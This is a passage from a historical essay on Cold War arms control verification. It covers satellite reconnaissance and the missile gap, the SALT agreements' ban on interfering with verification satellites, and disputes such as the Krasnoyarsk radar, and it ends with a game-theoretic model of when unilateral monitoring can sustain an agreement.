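| September 1961 | 10–25 | No dissent | About 50 | 75–125 |

People who worked on Corona remember the missile gap disappearing much sooner. In the recollections gathered by Clausen and Miller (2012), Eisenhower looked at Corona's results and concluded that there was no gap. He may well have thought so, but ten months after the first film came back, the agencies still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. They had not confirmed the location of any site outside the test range, although this proved little while large areas remained unphotographed. They based their estimate on the apparent pace of the programme and on how much they had probably missed.

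That changed over the summer of 1961. Analysts positively identified three missile complexes under construction. The launch pads closely resembled some at the test range, so the analysts now knew what to look for. By September they had good coverage of more than half the territory where the Soviets were most likely to put such missiles, and many suspected sites turned out to be empty. Early that month, intelligence officials concluded that the June figure was "probably too high", in the words of a document published by the State Department. The new estimate followed on 21 September.

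The September estimate drew on Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, as well as on satellites, according to the military writer John Gresham. Penkovsky's reports had little effect at first, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, because they clashed with what analysts expected and the analysts were not yet sure of him. The true number of launchers may have been even lower than the estimate, since Muszyński-Sulima writes that American agencies could find only six missiles. The analysts thought Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build few of their first, very cumbersome missiles and wait for a better one.

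The Army and Navy had come closest. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief had complained that his colleagues were overestimating because they treated failed searches as insufficient evidence that the missiles did not exist. His Air Force counterpart reasoned from what he took to be Soviet ambitions. Even in September 1961 he counted the Soviet Union's "aggressive foreign policy" as a sign that it had many missiles. Analysts who reasoned this way were easy to bluff, because they took Khrushchev's threats as evidence of weapons he was only pretending to have.

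The new numbers removed much of the fear of a surprise attack. In June the analysts had thought Soviet missiles might already be able to attack every operational Strategic Air Command base. In September they saw only a limited threat to US-based nuclear forces, though the missiles could still destroy cities. America's European allies had less reason for relief, because the September estimate also confirmed about 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most within range of NATO targets.

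The evidence also showed how exposed the Soviet force was. The fuller text in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) describes the complexes as highly vulnerable, with unprotected pads in pairs only three or four nautical miles apart. Khrushchev had worried about this trade-off between transparency and security in 1955, with some reason. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen sent Kennedy's military adviser a study of how a small surprise attack might destroy Soviet nuclear forces, though Kennedy did not order such an attack.

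The September forecast proved accurate for the next two years. By October 1963, the Soviets had 105 to 120 launchers in operation, according to that month's *National Intelligence Estimate* from the State Department. Later forecasts were too low. In 1964 analysts thought Moscow had given up trying to match the American arsenal. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* concludes that estimates in the 1960s underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to equal or overtake that arsenal. Analysts could use satellites to count the launchers under construction, but they still had to guess how many more the Soviets would decide to build.

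### Gilpatric's speech and the missiles in Cuba

John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the missile gap, but on 21 October 1961 his government announced that there was none. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told business leaders in Virginia that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. He added that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to believe Soviet boasts. He did not mention satellites or say how many missiles the Soviets had.

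Gilpatric stated the conclusion without revealing its source, something Eisenhower's officials had struggled to do over the bomber gap. The timing mattered because Khrushchev had been pressing the Western powers to give up their rights in Berlin, and Kennedy's officials wanted him and their allies to know that his nuclear threats no longer impressed them.

Soviet leaders already knew how few intercontinental missiles they had. They learned from Gilpatric's speech that the Americans knew it too and were prepared to say so. According to the June estimate, the Soviets had begun using their missiles for political pressure before any were operational, so a public correction took away some of their leverage. Seven months after the speech, Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

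The September figures show why putting missiles in Cuba might have appealed to Khrushchev. He had very few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil, but hundreds of launchers for shorter-range missiles. Those with a range of 1,100 nautical miles could hit Washington from Cuba. The Soviets planned to put 40 launchers on the island, some for a newer missile with about twice that range. Building more intercontinental missiles would have taken longer, and that programme was in trouble. American analysts later found that the Soviets had begun all 18 of their known intercontinental missile complexes before December 1961, and they blamed the break in starting new ones mainly on technical problems. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the missiles in Cuba would have evened out the balance of power as well as protecting the island.

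But the Soviet shortage of missiles would have troubled Khrushchev even without any speech. The United States was building new missiles quickly and openly, and it had placed medium-range missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border. He also had reason to fear for Cuba, which CIA-backed exiles had invaded in April 1961. He said he sent missiles there mainly to protect the island. That explanation is incomplete, because the Soviet troops and short-range weapons he also sent could have deterred an invasion without threatening American cities.

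Gilpatric's speech probably contributed to the decision by ending a bluff that had partly made up for the missing missiles. The imbalance itself was probably the larger cause, and we cannot tell from the order of events whether Khrushchev would have acted differently if Washington had kept quiet. Silence also carried a risk, since he could have kept using imaginary missiles to threaten Berlin. An observer who learns that a rival is weak has to decide separately whether to let the rival know, because doing so can frighten the rival even if the discovery reassured the observer.

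### From Sputnik to the Soviet campaign at the United Nations

Corona, like the U-2, was unilateral monitoring, but it was much harder to call illegal. International conventions gave each country control of the airspace above its territory but did not define its upper limit. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which passed over the United States and many other countries without their permission. *Reconnaissance Satellites*, a 1967 law article by Soraghan, reports the common view that freedom to orbit became a customary rule because the countries below did not protest.

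Muszyński-Sulima treats Sputnik as a clear Soviet message that national airspace ended below orbit. That may overstate Moscow's foresight. A right to pass overhead also did not obviously include a right to take photographs, a distinction Soviet lawyers soon relied on.

In 1962 the Soviet Union asked the United Nations to condemn gathering intelligence from space. Soviet spokesmen argued that spy satellites were military and therefore not "peaceful", the word both governments had been using to describe the proper purposes of space. They also argued that collecting strategic information from inside another country was espionage wherever the observer was. The Americans replied that "peaceful" meant non-aggressive, and that national sovereignty did not extend as high as satellites flew. They also claimed a right of self-defence, which they said entitled an open society to make up for a closed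 society's advantage. Czechoslovakia and Romania supported the Soviet text, while Britain and Australia joined the United States in opposing it.

By then the Soviet Union had its own spy satellites, called Zenit. One reached orbit in April 1962 under the name Kosmos 4, although Muszyński-Sulima dates the first to 1963. So for about a year, Soviet diplomats denounced something their own military was doing. Their arguments began to shift in the spring of 1963. The Soviet delegate told a United Nations committee that a ban on military uses of space would have to wait for general disarmament, and the Czechoslovak delegate opposed a clause against using space for war. They still maintained that reconnaissance was illegal.

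Later that year the protests stopped. In December 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a set of principles for outer space that did not mention reconnaissance. The Soviet government had dropped the issue without admitting it had been wrong. In 1967 Soraghan still found the Soviet legal position vague and possibly changing.

### Kennedy accepts a ban without inspection

Meanwhile, the two governments were discussing whether to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. In August 1957, before anyone had launched a satellite, the United States and three allies proposed that the United Nations inspect spacecraft. Eisenhower asked for verification again in 1960, when he suggested banning nuclear weapons in space. Once the Americans had secret satellites in orbit, inspection became a threat to them too.

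Porteous (2025) reports in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* that a secret committee from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office unanimously advised Kennedy against any ban. Its members feared that inspectors would expose the spy satellites, and they knew that the United States could not detect a nuclear weapon in orbit. In July 1962 Kennedy asked whether Americans had to insist on inspection in every case, and what their own intelligence systems could detect instead.

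Moscow had the same reservations. In September 1963 the Soviet diplomat Igor Usachev privately told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that his government had been "very wary" of inspection. Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist on it, and Gromyko soon publicly proposed a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. In October the General Assembly adopted a resolution in which both countries pledged not to put them there.

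This was a large risk for a government that normally refused to sign agreements it could not verify. The Americans planned an interceptor that could approach a suspicious satellite, perhaps carrying a detector for nuclear material, but it never flew. One of Kennedy's advisers thought there would be reason to worry if 100 to 500 objects appeared in orbit. His remark suggests that the risk seemed bearable because a few hidden bombs would have added little to the missiles each side already had on the ground, and nobody could launch hundreds of satellites unnoticed.

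That reasoning fails if a single weapon can do great harm. In July 1962, an American nuclear test in space damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. In 2024, the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, and President Vladimir Putin denied it. Porteous argues that the lack of inspection has become dangerous because other countries have no agreed way to settle such a dispute.

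The ban became part of the Outer Space Treaty, which 62 countries signed in January 1967. The treaty lets all states explore and use outer space, and reserves only the Moon and other celestial bodies for exclusively peaceful purposes. Egypt, Argentina and India wanted to extend that restriction to all of space, but both superpowers refused. Soraghan infers that they did not want to reopen their argument over whether spy satellites were peaceful. The treaty allows visits to bases on the Moon but not to satellites orbiting the Earth, so neither side had to show the other its cameras.

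### Why did Moscow tolerate satellites after refusing aircraft?

The Soviet Union tolerated American reconnaissance satellites partly because it could not stop them. The Soviets eventually shot down a U-2, but they did not test an interceptor against a target in space until 1968. Still, they could have kept protesting, as they had over the first U-2 flight. Another reason for their silence is that they were flying satellites of their own. Unlike a spy plane, which had to enter foreign airspace deliberately, almost any satellite in a useful orbit crossed other countries, so a rule against overflight would have hampered the Soviet space programme too.

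Having its own cameras in orbit must have changed what Moscow stood to gain or lose by opposing reconnaissance satellites. Zenit could photograph military sites that American newspapers did not describe. But this seems not to have been enough by itself to end the Soviet campaign against the satellites, which continued for about a year after the first Zenit flight. The campaign ended in the same months that relations improved more widely and the two governments signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Russian archives on the satellites remain mostly closed, so it is hard to say how much each development mattered.

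The secret Khrushchev had protected in 1955 had also lost most of its value. By the end of 1961 the Americans knew he had few missiles and had said so publicly. Secrecy could still hide new weapons, but it could no longer hide the existing Soviet weakness, which was shrinking anyway. By October 1963 about 20 of the Soviet launchers were in hardened underground silos, where knowing their location helped an attacker less.

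Satellites were also easier to tolerate politically. They carried no pilot for the Soviets to put on trial, and an unarmed satellite did not look like a bomber on its way to a target. Eisenhower was so anxious to avoid provoking an objection that he ordered secrecy about the first Corona pictures, and workers who misunderstood the instruction beat the empty capsule to pieces. Both governments reported their launches to a United Nations registry that began in 1962, but they did not have to reveal what the satellites were for. Soviet leaders could accept satellites by ceasing to complain, without giving the public consent that Open Skies had required. This silent acceptance also left both sides' satellites without any explicit protection against attack.

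## The SALT agreements and the ban on interfering with verification satellites, 1969–1983

By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were photographing each other from orbit, but neither had promised to leave the other's satellites alone. They made that promise in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, which opened in Helsinki in November 1969. On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow that limited nuclear forces and protected the means of verifying those limits.

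The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited weapons for shooting down incoming missiles. It allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, according to the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. Each area could have up to 100 interceptors, and the two had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not grow into a nationwide shield. In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one area each. The Soviets kept theirs around Moscow, while the Americans chose a missile field in North Dakota and had stopped operating its defences by 1976, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *ABM Treaty*.

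The treaty limited missile defences because a country with good ones might be tempted to strike first, expecting its interceptors to stop the few enemy missiles that survived. Each side remained open to retaliation, which left the other with a secure second strike.

The Interim Agreement froze offensive launchers for five years. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study from a conservative think tank, puts the land-based totals at about 1,618 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. The Soviets could also have up to 62 modern missile submarines with 950 launchers, but above 740 they had to dismantle an older launcher for each one they added.

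The most important limits were on things satellites could count. The negotiators counted launchers instead of missiles because a silo was slow to build and stayed in one place, while a spare missile could be stored out of sight in a warehouse. This meant they did not need inspectors, which Moscow had refused when Washington proposed a missile freeze in 1964.

### The three paragraphs of Article XII

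Article XII of the ABM Treaty sets the rules for how the two sides monitor each other. Article V of the Interim Agreement, reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), repeats them almost word for word.

In the first paragraph, each side undertook to use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal" to check compliance, in a manner consistent with generally recognised principles of international law. The negotiators never listed these means, which included satellites, ground stations and aircraft. Gleason and Riesbeck, who studied the term for the Aerospace Corporation, found no definition of it in the arms control treaties or their negotiating records. The reference to international law left open the old argument over whether spying from orbit was legal. According to a declassified paper released by the National Reconnaissance Office, the Soviets consistently refused to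 accept "espionage" as a permitted means. American lawyers could read the paragraph as approving their satellites, while Soviet lawyers could read it as approving only their use to check compliance with the treaty. As late as 1979, a scholar at the Soviet Academy of Sciences argued that gathering any other intelligence from orbit was unlawful.

The second paragraph bars each side from interfering with the other's national technical means while they operate as the first paragraph requires. Destroying a satellite would plainly break this rule, but the negotiators did not say whether briefly jamming one or aiming a radar beam at it would.

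This protection covered satellites only when they were used for verification, such as counting silos to check the Interim Agreement. But the same satellite could also be used on the same pass for unprotected work, such as choosing targets for bombers. Because neither government would say which satellites it used for verification, the other could not safely assume that any of them was unprotected. Gleason and Riesbeck conclude that the ban came to cover practically all of both countries' military and intelligence satellites.

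In the third paragraph, both sides promised not to use deliberate concealment that impedes verification. They exempted their current practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. But they did not record what those practices were in 1972, which made it hard to prove later that a cover was new. They could also hide anything the agreements did not limit.

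The vagueness suited both governments, because a precise text would have forced the United States to describe its satellites and the Soviet Union to approve of them. Gleason and Riesbeck explain that it also protected secret sources and methods, left room for new technology and kept a would-be cheater unsure of what the other side could see. The Soviets could protect their own satellites without withdrawing their objection to espionage.

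Later treaties on nuclear tests, medium-range missiles and long-range forces included similar protections, as the arms control analyst Michael Krepon pointed out in defence of New START. That 2010 treaty lapsed in 2026, ending this line of agreements.

### Negotiating about satellites without mentioning them

American officials had argued about this secrecy before the talks began. In 1968 the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to admit that the satellites existed and discuss them frankly with the Soviets. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the CIA and the Pentagon defeated the idea, according to an internal NRO note. In May 1969 officials decided to use only the phrase "national means of verification" in the talks and not to explain it publicly.

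That month Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, suggested a way around the problem. The Space Review describes his top-secret proposal for an open satellite system used only to verify a treaty. Neither government would have to reveal anything about its spy satellites. If a secret satellite found a violation, the open one could take a picture to show the other side. Staff at the National Reconnaissance Office thought an arms control satellite had some advantages as a credible means of verification but considered the proposal politically dangerous and premature. The government did not adopt it.

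Paine's proposal would have produced evidence that Congress and other countries could examine for themselves. Like Open Skies, it would also have required both governments to consent publicly to being photographed. By 1969 they were already photographing each other without such consent.

The talks also helped save one of the secret satellites. In spring 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled Hexagon, a planned successor to Corona that would cover as much ground as Corona in about as much detail as Gambit. CIA officials replied that the American proposals for SALT all depended on Hexagon's photographs. Nixon restored Hexagon and instead cancelled the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a crewed reconnaissance station.

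At the end of the negotiations, the Americans tried to get a clearer legal footing for their satellites. They planned to read a statement into the record that the duty to use lawful means would not require either side to change how it was operating its satellites. The Soviets had agreed to remain silent, which the Americans could have taken as consent. On 2 February 1972 the Soviets changed their minds and said that if the Americans read out the statement, they would reply that Article XII was adequate without it.

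The American agencies disagreed about what to do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted both sides to agree that current practices were legal, and the defence secretary's office wanted at least a formal American statement. The State Department, the CIA and the arms control agency preferred to say nothing. Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the National Reconnaissance Office, wrote its memo on the dispute, *A Relevant Issue for SALT VII, Helsinki* (1972). He speculated that without a statement the Soviets might one day challenge the satellites, or American listening posts in other countries.

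The final agreements did not include the statement, so the Soviets had written permission to keep building as they always had, but the Americans had none to keep watching. Some Soviet officials continued to call the satellites illegal into the late 1970s. The satellites kept flying, so the omission probably did the Americans little harm.

Coyle's colleagues worried more that negotiators expected too much of the satellites. In January 1971 one officer wrote that Coyle needed to "temper the optimism" on all sides about what the satellites could do. A month later Coyle complained that other agencies were speaking for the reconnaissance office and writing their optimism into official studies. The office had calculated that, in the worst case, SALT would require six Hexagon and six Gambit launches a year instead of four of each, costing an extra $144 million. Much of that would pay for searching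 built-up areas twice every six months for mobile missile defences.

The expense turned out to be unnecessary. By 1975 the office was launching only two of each type of satellite a year, because the satellites had improved and the ABM Treaty was easy to monitor from above. The warnings about the quality of weapons were sounder than those about their number. According to another declassified paper from the National Reconnaissance Office, counting launchers is easier than establishing what kind of warhead they carry. It concludes that the agreements protected observation of a shrinking share of what affected strategic stability.

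The U.S. government still would not admit that the satellites existed. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, decided in 1972 that disclosure was unnecessary, and official papers used only the treaty's phrase, "national technical means of verification." Supporters of arms control therefore had to ask the public to trust a safeguard they could not describe. In October 1978, with a second SALT agreement approaching, President Jimmy Carter publicly acknowledged that the United States used photographic satellites to monitor arms control.

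### Why a ban on multiple warheads could not be defined

During the talks, American officials considered banning tests of missiles with several warheads that could each be aimed at a different target. These warheads, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), favoured the attacker. If each warhead has an even chance of destroying a silo, a missile with one warhead destroys half a silo on average, while a missile with three destroys one and a half. An attacker with three-warhead missiles could then destroy more missiles than it used.

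A satellite could not see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, but radars could track the objects that a multiple-warhead missile released in space during a test. A ban on releasing multiple objects therefore looked promising, but it would also have applied to American reconnaissance satellites, which released capsules to return their film to Earth.

Officials asked the National Reconnaissance Office for a definition that would cover warheads but not capsules. Colonel Lew Allen replied in *Impact of Collateral MIRV Test Bans on Satellite Intelligence Collection Systems* (October 1969) that his staff had tried and could not find one. The table lists his reasons.

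| What an observer could detect | Film capsules | Why this did not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Number released | Two from Corona or Gambit, five from Hexagon | A MIRV test also releases several objects |
| Timing | Usually one a week | The interval could be much shorter |
| Slowing in the atmosphere | Early, at high altitude | Test warheads could be built to slow early too |
| Weight | About 250 to 800 pounds | A MIRV could be tested at almost any weight |
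| Radio signals | Tracking beacon and reports on the capsule's condition | The signals did not reveal the capsule's purpose |
| Propulsion | A small rocket to leave orbit | Each warhead might also have a rocket |

Even detailed knowledge of a falling object would have revealed little about the release mechanism that made a MIRV possible. General Electric had developed many of the capsules as well as earlier warheads, and both used some of the same re-entry techniques.

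A rule against suspicious changes would not have helped either. Hexagon was about to carry more capsules than any earlier American satellite, so its first launch would have given the Soviets grounds to complain. Someone allowed to open a capsule could have identified what it was immediately, but would also have seen the film.

A week before Allen's answer, Elliot Richardson of the State Department was unhappy that a panel of officials could not produce a definition either. He planned to look for one himself, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals* (1969). The 1972 agreements did not restrict MIRVs, partly because of verification and partly because the United States was well ahead in developing them and its military did not want to stop. Officials also thought a test ban would bind the United States more tightly than the Soviet Union,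 since Congress would never pay for secret tests.

A similar problem arose with the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile that some American officials thought could be turned into a defence against ballistic missiles. The negotiators partly solved it in the ABM Treaty, which forbade both sides to give non-ABM missiles and radars such a capability or to test them "in an ABM mode". The United States then announced which tests it would count, such as firing an anti-aircraft missile at a re-entry vehicle or to a height that no aircraft could reach. An observer could look for those tests without judging what the missile could do.

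Allen, by then a general, pointed out in August 1972 that this committed the United States to detecting such tests, and that the Soviets could carry them out without sending any radio data. The approach also required a difference between permitted and forbidden tests that was visible from a distance, and nobody had found one for film capsules and warheads.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

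Satellites could detect suspicious activity that officials could not explain. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty therefore created the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet delegations could discuss ambiguous activities, unintended interference with national technical means, and procedures for destroying weapons. Either side could volunteer extra information. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the commission could not impose sanctions. American intelligence and policy officials reviewed the evidence, and the president decided whether to raise it with the Soviets.

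The State Department described the commission's early cases in a February 1978 report to the Senate, which the Heritage Foundation quotes at length while disputing many of its conclusions. One case began in 1973, when the United States found about 150 new silos of an unfamiliar design in Soviet missile fields. If they were for missiles, the Soviets were breaking the Interim Agreement on a large scale. The Soviets said they were underground launch control centres, although their doors and suspension equipment resembled those of a missile silo. The Americans kept watching and asking questions, and closed the case in early 1977 because the silos were being used as control centres.

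In another case, the Soviets admitted a failure in the commission before the Americans complained. By 1976 they had to dismantle 51 old launchers to make room for new ones on submarines, but they were late with 41. They promised to finish by 1 June and agreed that no more missile submarines would begin sea trials until they had, and they kept both promises.

Other complaints ended without agreement on who was right. In 1974 the Americans noticed that the Soviets were hiding more of their work on strategic weapons. The Soviets had reportedly covered parts of submarine yards, which they called a standard practice older than SALT. The United States said the concealment might eventually impede verification, and by early 1975 it had stopped increasing. In 1977 the Soviets stretched a net over a missile test silo. They denied that the Interim Agreement applied to it but took the net down.

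A complaint could also come too late. The Soviets stopped using an SA-5 radar during ballistic missile tests after the United States objected. The Heritage Foundation reports that they had already carried out more than a dozen such tests, enough to learn what they wanted.

The commission could do even less when the two sides had never agreed on a rule. In 1972 the Soviets refused to define a "heavy" missile, so the Americans announced their own definition. Three years later, the Soviets began replacing a missile of 69 cubic metres with the SS-19, which was about 100 cubic metres. They had agreed only that the dimensions of a silo would not grow by more than 10 to 15 per cent. A silo 15 per cent deeper and 15 per cent wider has about 52 per cent more volume. Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, said the increase was meant to apply to only one dimension. But the Americans found no silos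 enlarged beyond the agreed percentage, and the State Department accepted that the SS-19 was legal.

The State Department was defending a record that the Carter administration needed for its next treaty, and the Heritage Foundation thought the Soviets were exploiting every loophole, but they mostly agreed about what the Soviets had done. The cases suggest that private discussion resolved misunderstandings and breaches that Moscow did not mind ending. These may have been most of the problems that arose in the 1970s.

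Secrecy made some complaints difficult. When a Soviet missile-defence radar near Moscow illuminated an American intelligence satellite, the State Department wanted to protest this as interference, according to The Space Review. The reconnaissance office objected, because a protest would have shown the Soviets that the satellite had recorded the radar's signals.

### Weapons that could destroy satellites

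The Soviet anti-satellite weapon was a satellite that manoeuvred close to its target and exploded, spraying the target with metal fragments. The Soviets began testing it in the late 1960s. A series of tests in October 1970, during the SALT talks, prompted French press reports that the Soviets had interfered with an American satellite. The reconnaissance office had no sign of this, but the reports made NATO governments worry that the agreement might lack a specific ban on interference.

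The ban covered using an anti-satellite weapon against verification satellites, but not building or testing one. The Soviets paused their tests in 1971, perhaps to help the negotiations, and resumed them in 1976. The State Department's 1978 report found that the Soviet programme broke no agreement, because none prohibited developing such weapons.

American officials were not sure how freely they could respond to Soviet anti-satellite activities. In March 1973 the National Reconnaissance Office's *U.S. Compliance with SALT* asked the Pentagon to keep track of the armed forces' own anti-satellite work in light of the agreements. That June, in *U.S. Responses to Soviet Anti-Satellite Activities*, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Rush warned that a new American anti-satellite weapon would raise questions about the country's intentions so soon after it had promised not to interfere with verification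 satellites, though he acknowledged that the Soviets had gone ahead regardless.

By 1976 the caution was fading. In July President Gerald Ford ordered better protection for military and intelligence satellites, and the reconnaissance office drew up a plan. According to the plan's declassified summary, described in The Space Review's *Battle for the heavens*, the office had assumed that both sides saw reconnaissance satellites as stabilising in a crisis and would leave them alone. It now expected Soviet interceptors to reach targets as high as 2,500 nautical miles, and it feared that lasers and jamming would follow. Satellites could dodge interceptors, deceive their sensors or be launched in greater numbers, but dodging used up fuel and interrupted reconnaissance.

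The plan ranked Hexagon and Gambit, which did much of the verification, among the least critical satellites in a crisis because their film took so long to come back. It ranked Kennen, a new satellite that could transmit pictures almost immediately, among the most critical. Fast pictures could calm a crisis by showing that an enemy was not preparing to attack. They could also help a commander find targets, which gave the enemy a reason to destroy the satellite first. The ban on interference gave little guidance for that situation because it protected satellites only in their role as a means of verification.

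The United States later developed its own anti-satellite weapon. The two governments discussed limits on these weapons in 1978 and 1979 but reached no agreement. The Soviets announced a moratorium on launching anti-satellite weapons in 1983, and in 1985 an American fighter fired a missile that destroyed an old American satellite. Neither country is known to have destroyed the other's satellites during the Cold War. The treaty rule may have contributed to this restraint, but so did the risk of retaliation and the danger that an attack on satellites would look like the start of a war.

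A less destructive kind of attack would have been harder to recognise. In 1975, intense infrared radiation from the western Soviet Union affected sensors on American satellites, and some analysts suspected that the Soviets were trying to blind them with lasers. The State Department concluded that the radiation came from several large fires along broken gas pipelines. The Heritage Foundation doubted this, citing a report in the trade magazine *Aviation Week* that weather satellites had found no natural source and that the radiation was 10 to 1,000 times as intense as a missile launch or a fire. But the Foundation noted that the locations did not match any known Soviet test site, which makes a laser experiment less likely.

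The published evidence does not settle the question, but it does show that a ban on interference is hard to enforce if the victim cannot tell an attack from an accident. By late 1976 the Americans had put simple sensors on their Hexagon and Kennen satellites to detect laser attacks, and they planned better ones to reduce this ambiguity.

### Encrypted telemetry and SALT II

During a test flight, a missile sends engineers a stream of radio measurements called telemetry. American ground stations, ships, aircraft and satellites recorded these signals from Soviet tests, and analysts used them to work out how far a missile could fly and how much it could carry. The 1972 agreements did not mention telemetry, so if the Soviets encrypted it, the Americans could object only on the grounds that this was deliberate concealment.

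One early dispute concerned the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile that the Interim Agreement did not limit. Critics charged that the Soviets had encrypted its test data. According to the Heritage Foundation, American analysts decoded some of it and concluded that the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. If the Soviets replaced the ballast with fuel, the missile might reach the United States. The State Department rejected the charge of illegal concealment and said it would detect the long-range tests needed for such a change.

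Telemetry mattered more for SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, because that treaty limited the characteristics of missiles as well as their number. The negotiators agreed to a compromise under which each side could encrypt its telemetry unless this impeded verification.

This rule was hard to apply because the country testing a missile chose what to encrypt, and the country listening had to show that it needed the missing data. If the Americans complained about a particular signal, they would reveal which signals they could intercept and what they learned from them, but the Soviets could answer a more general complaint by saying that the hidden data had nothing to do with the treaty. The transparency–security trade-off therefore affected the observer too.

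The Senate never voted on SALT II, though both governments said they would generally observe its limits. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviets of violating the telemetry rule. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*, from about 1984, also cites reports that the Soviets had begun jamming satellites that monitored their missile tests. Jamming would have been a clearer breach than encryption. But the reports relied on unnamed intelligence experts, and Heritage used the reports to argue for an American anti-satellite weapon.

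### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In the summer of 1983, American satellites found a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was hundreds of miles from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. Under Article VI of the ABM Treaty, new radars for early warning of a missile attack had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, because a radar deep inside the country could also help interceptors defend the interior. Such radars took years to build, so a network of them would have been an early sign of a nationwide defence.

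A satellite could check the radar's location and direction, but the two sides disagreed about what the radar was for. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed anywhere. Space-tracking and early-warning radars can look much alike, but the Americans replied that this one closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars and pointed the wrong way for tracking most satellites.

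The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the Soviets repeated their explanation and kept building the radar. They let American congressmen visit the unfinished site in 1987. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and the government agreed to dismantle it. Later accounts indicate that the radar was meant to close a gap in the warning system for missiles from the north Pacific, and that planners put it inland because building in the far north-east would have cost more.

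The satellites found the radar years before it could operate, which gave the United States time to respond if the Soviets built more. But the United States could not make the Soviets stop construction, and it took six years and new leadership in Moscow before they admitted the violation.

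## When watching from outside was enough and when inspectors were needed, 1964–1987

American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar because it was enormous and could not move. Missiles on trucks were much harder to track. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned a whole class of such missiles and stationed inspectors outside each other's factories. Moscow had refused such inspections for decades, and the 1972 agreements did not include them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* why rivals can sometimes rely on satellites and spies, sometimes need inspectors, and usually reach no agreement at all.

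An arms race costs both sides money and often leaves them roughly where they started, so both could gain by agreeing to avoid it. The usual explanation for their failure to agree is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a government can remove the doubt by letting its rival look. They argue that governments refuse to do this because of the transparency–security trade-off, which had divided Eisenhower and Zhukov in 1955, and they built a mathematical model of it.

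### The watching state and the watched state

The model has two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. In each round, the watching state can act against its rival by going to war, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces. Otherwise, it offers a settlement of their dispute. The watched state then decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer and, if it accepts, whether to spend money on new weapons.

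Each attempt to arm has a fixed chance of success. A success becomes known immediately, because a newly armed state wants its rival to notice. A failed attempt may go undetected, and the state can try again in the next round. The watching state can miss an attempt but never sees one that did not happen, so the model leaves out the false alarms that worried Schelling. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number of false alarms would not change their results much, but that many would make agreements harder to keep, because honest states would sometimes be punished.

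If the watched state stays closed, its rival has to rely on unilateral monitoring. Opening up makes cheating easier to detect but may also help the rival in a war or an arms race.

Without an agreement, the watched state in the model arms and stays closed. Everyone expects it to arm, so it has no need to hide this. Coe and Vaynman show in their online appendix that it stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict. A government with nothing illegal to hide can therefore have a good reason to keep inspectors out.

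### How good does outside observation have to be?

An agreement saves the two states the cost of arming or fighting, and the watching state can use some of that saving to reward its rival for complying. An agreement that relies on unilateral monitoring is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG.

- δ is the value of a benefit in the next round compared with the same benefit now, and is less than 1.
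- λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not succeeded.
- S is what the two states together gain from having an agreement.
- k is the cost of one round of arming.
- G is how much better off the watched state is if it arms successfully than if its rival catches and punishes it.

The right side is the expected gain from cheating for one round. The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose. The cheater loses its reward if the attempt succeeds, with probability λ, or if the attempt fails and the watching state notices, with probability τ(1 − λ). The reward cannot be larger than S, because the watching state would do better without the agreement if it had to give more than that.

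With the invented values δ = 0.95, k = 0.1, S = 2, G = 10 and λ = 0.1, cheating gains −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10, or 0.85. The expected loss is 0.19 + 1.71τ, so τ must be at least 0.39 for the loss to outweigh the gain.

| Chance of success per round (λ) | Expected gain from cheating | Expected loss if detection is certain | Detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 1.90 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 1.90 | 0.93 |
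| 0.3 | 2.75 | 1.90 | No level is enough |

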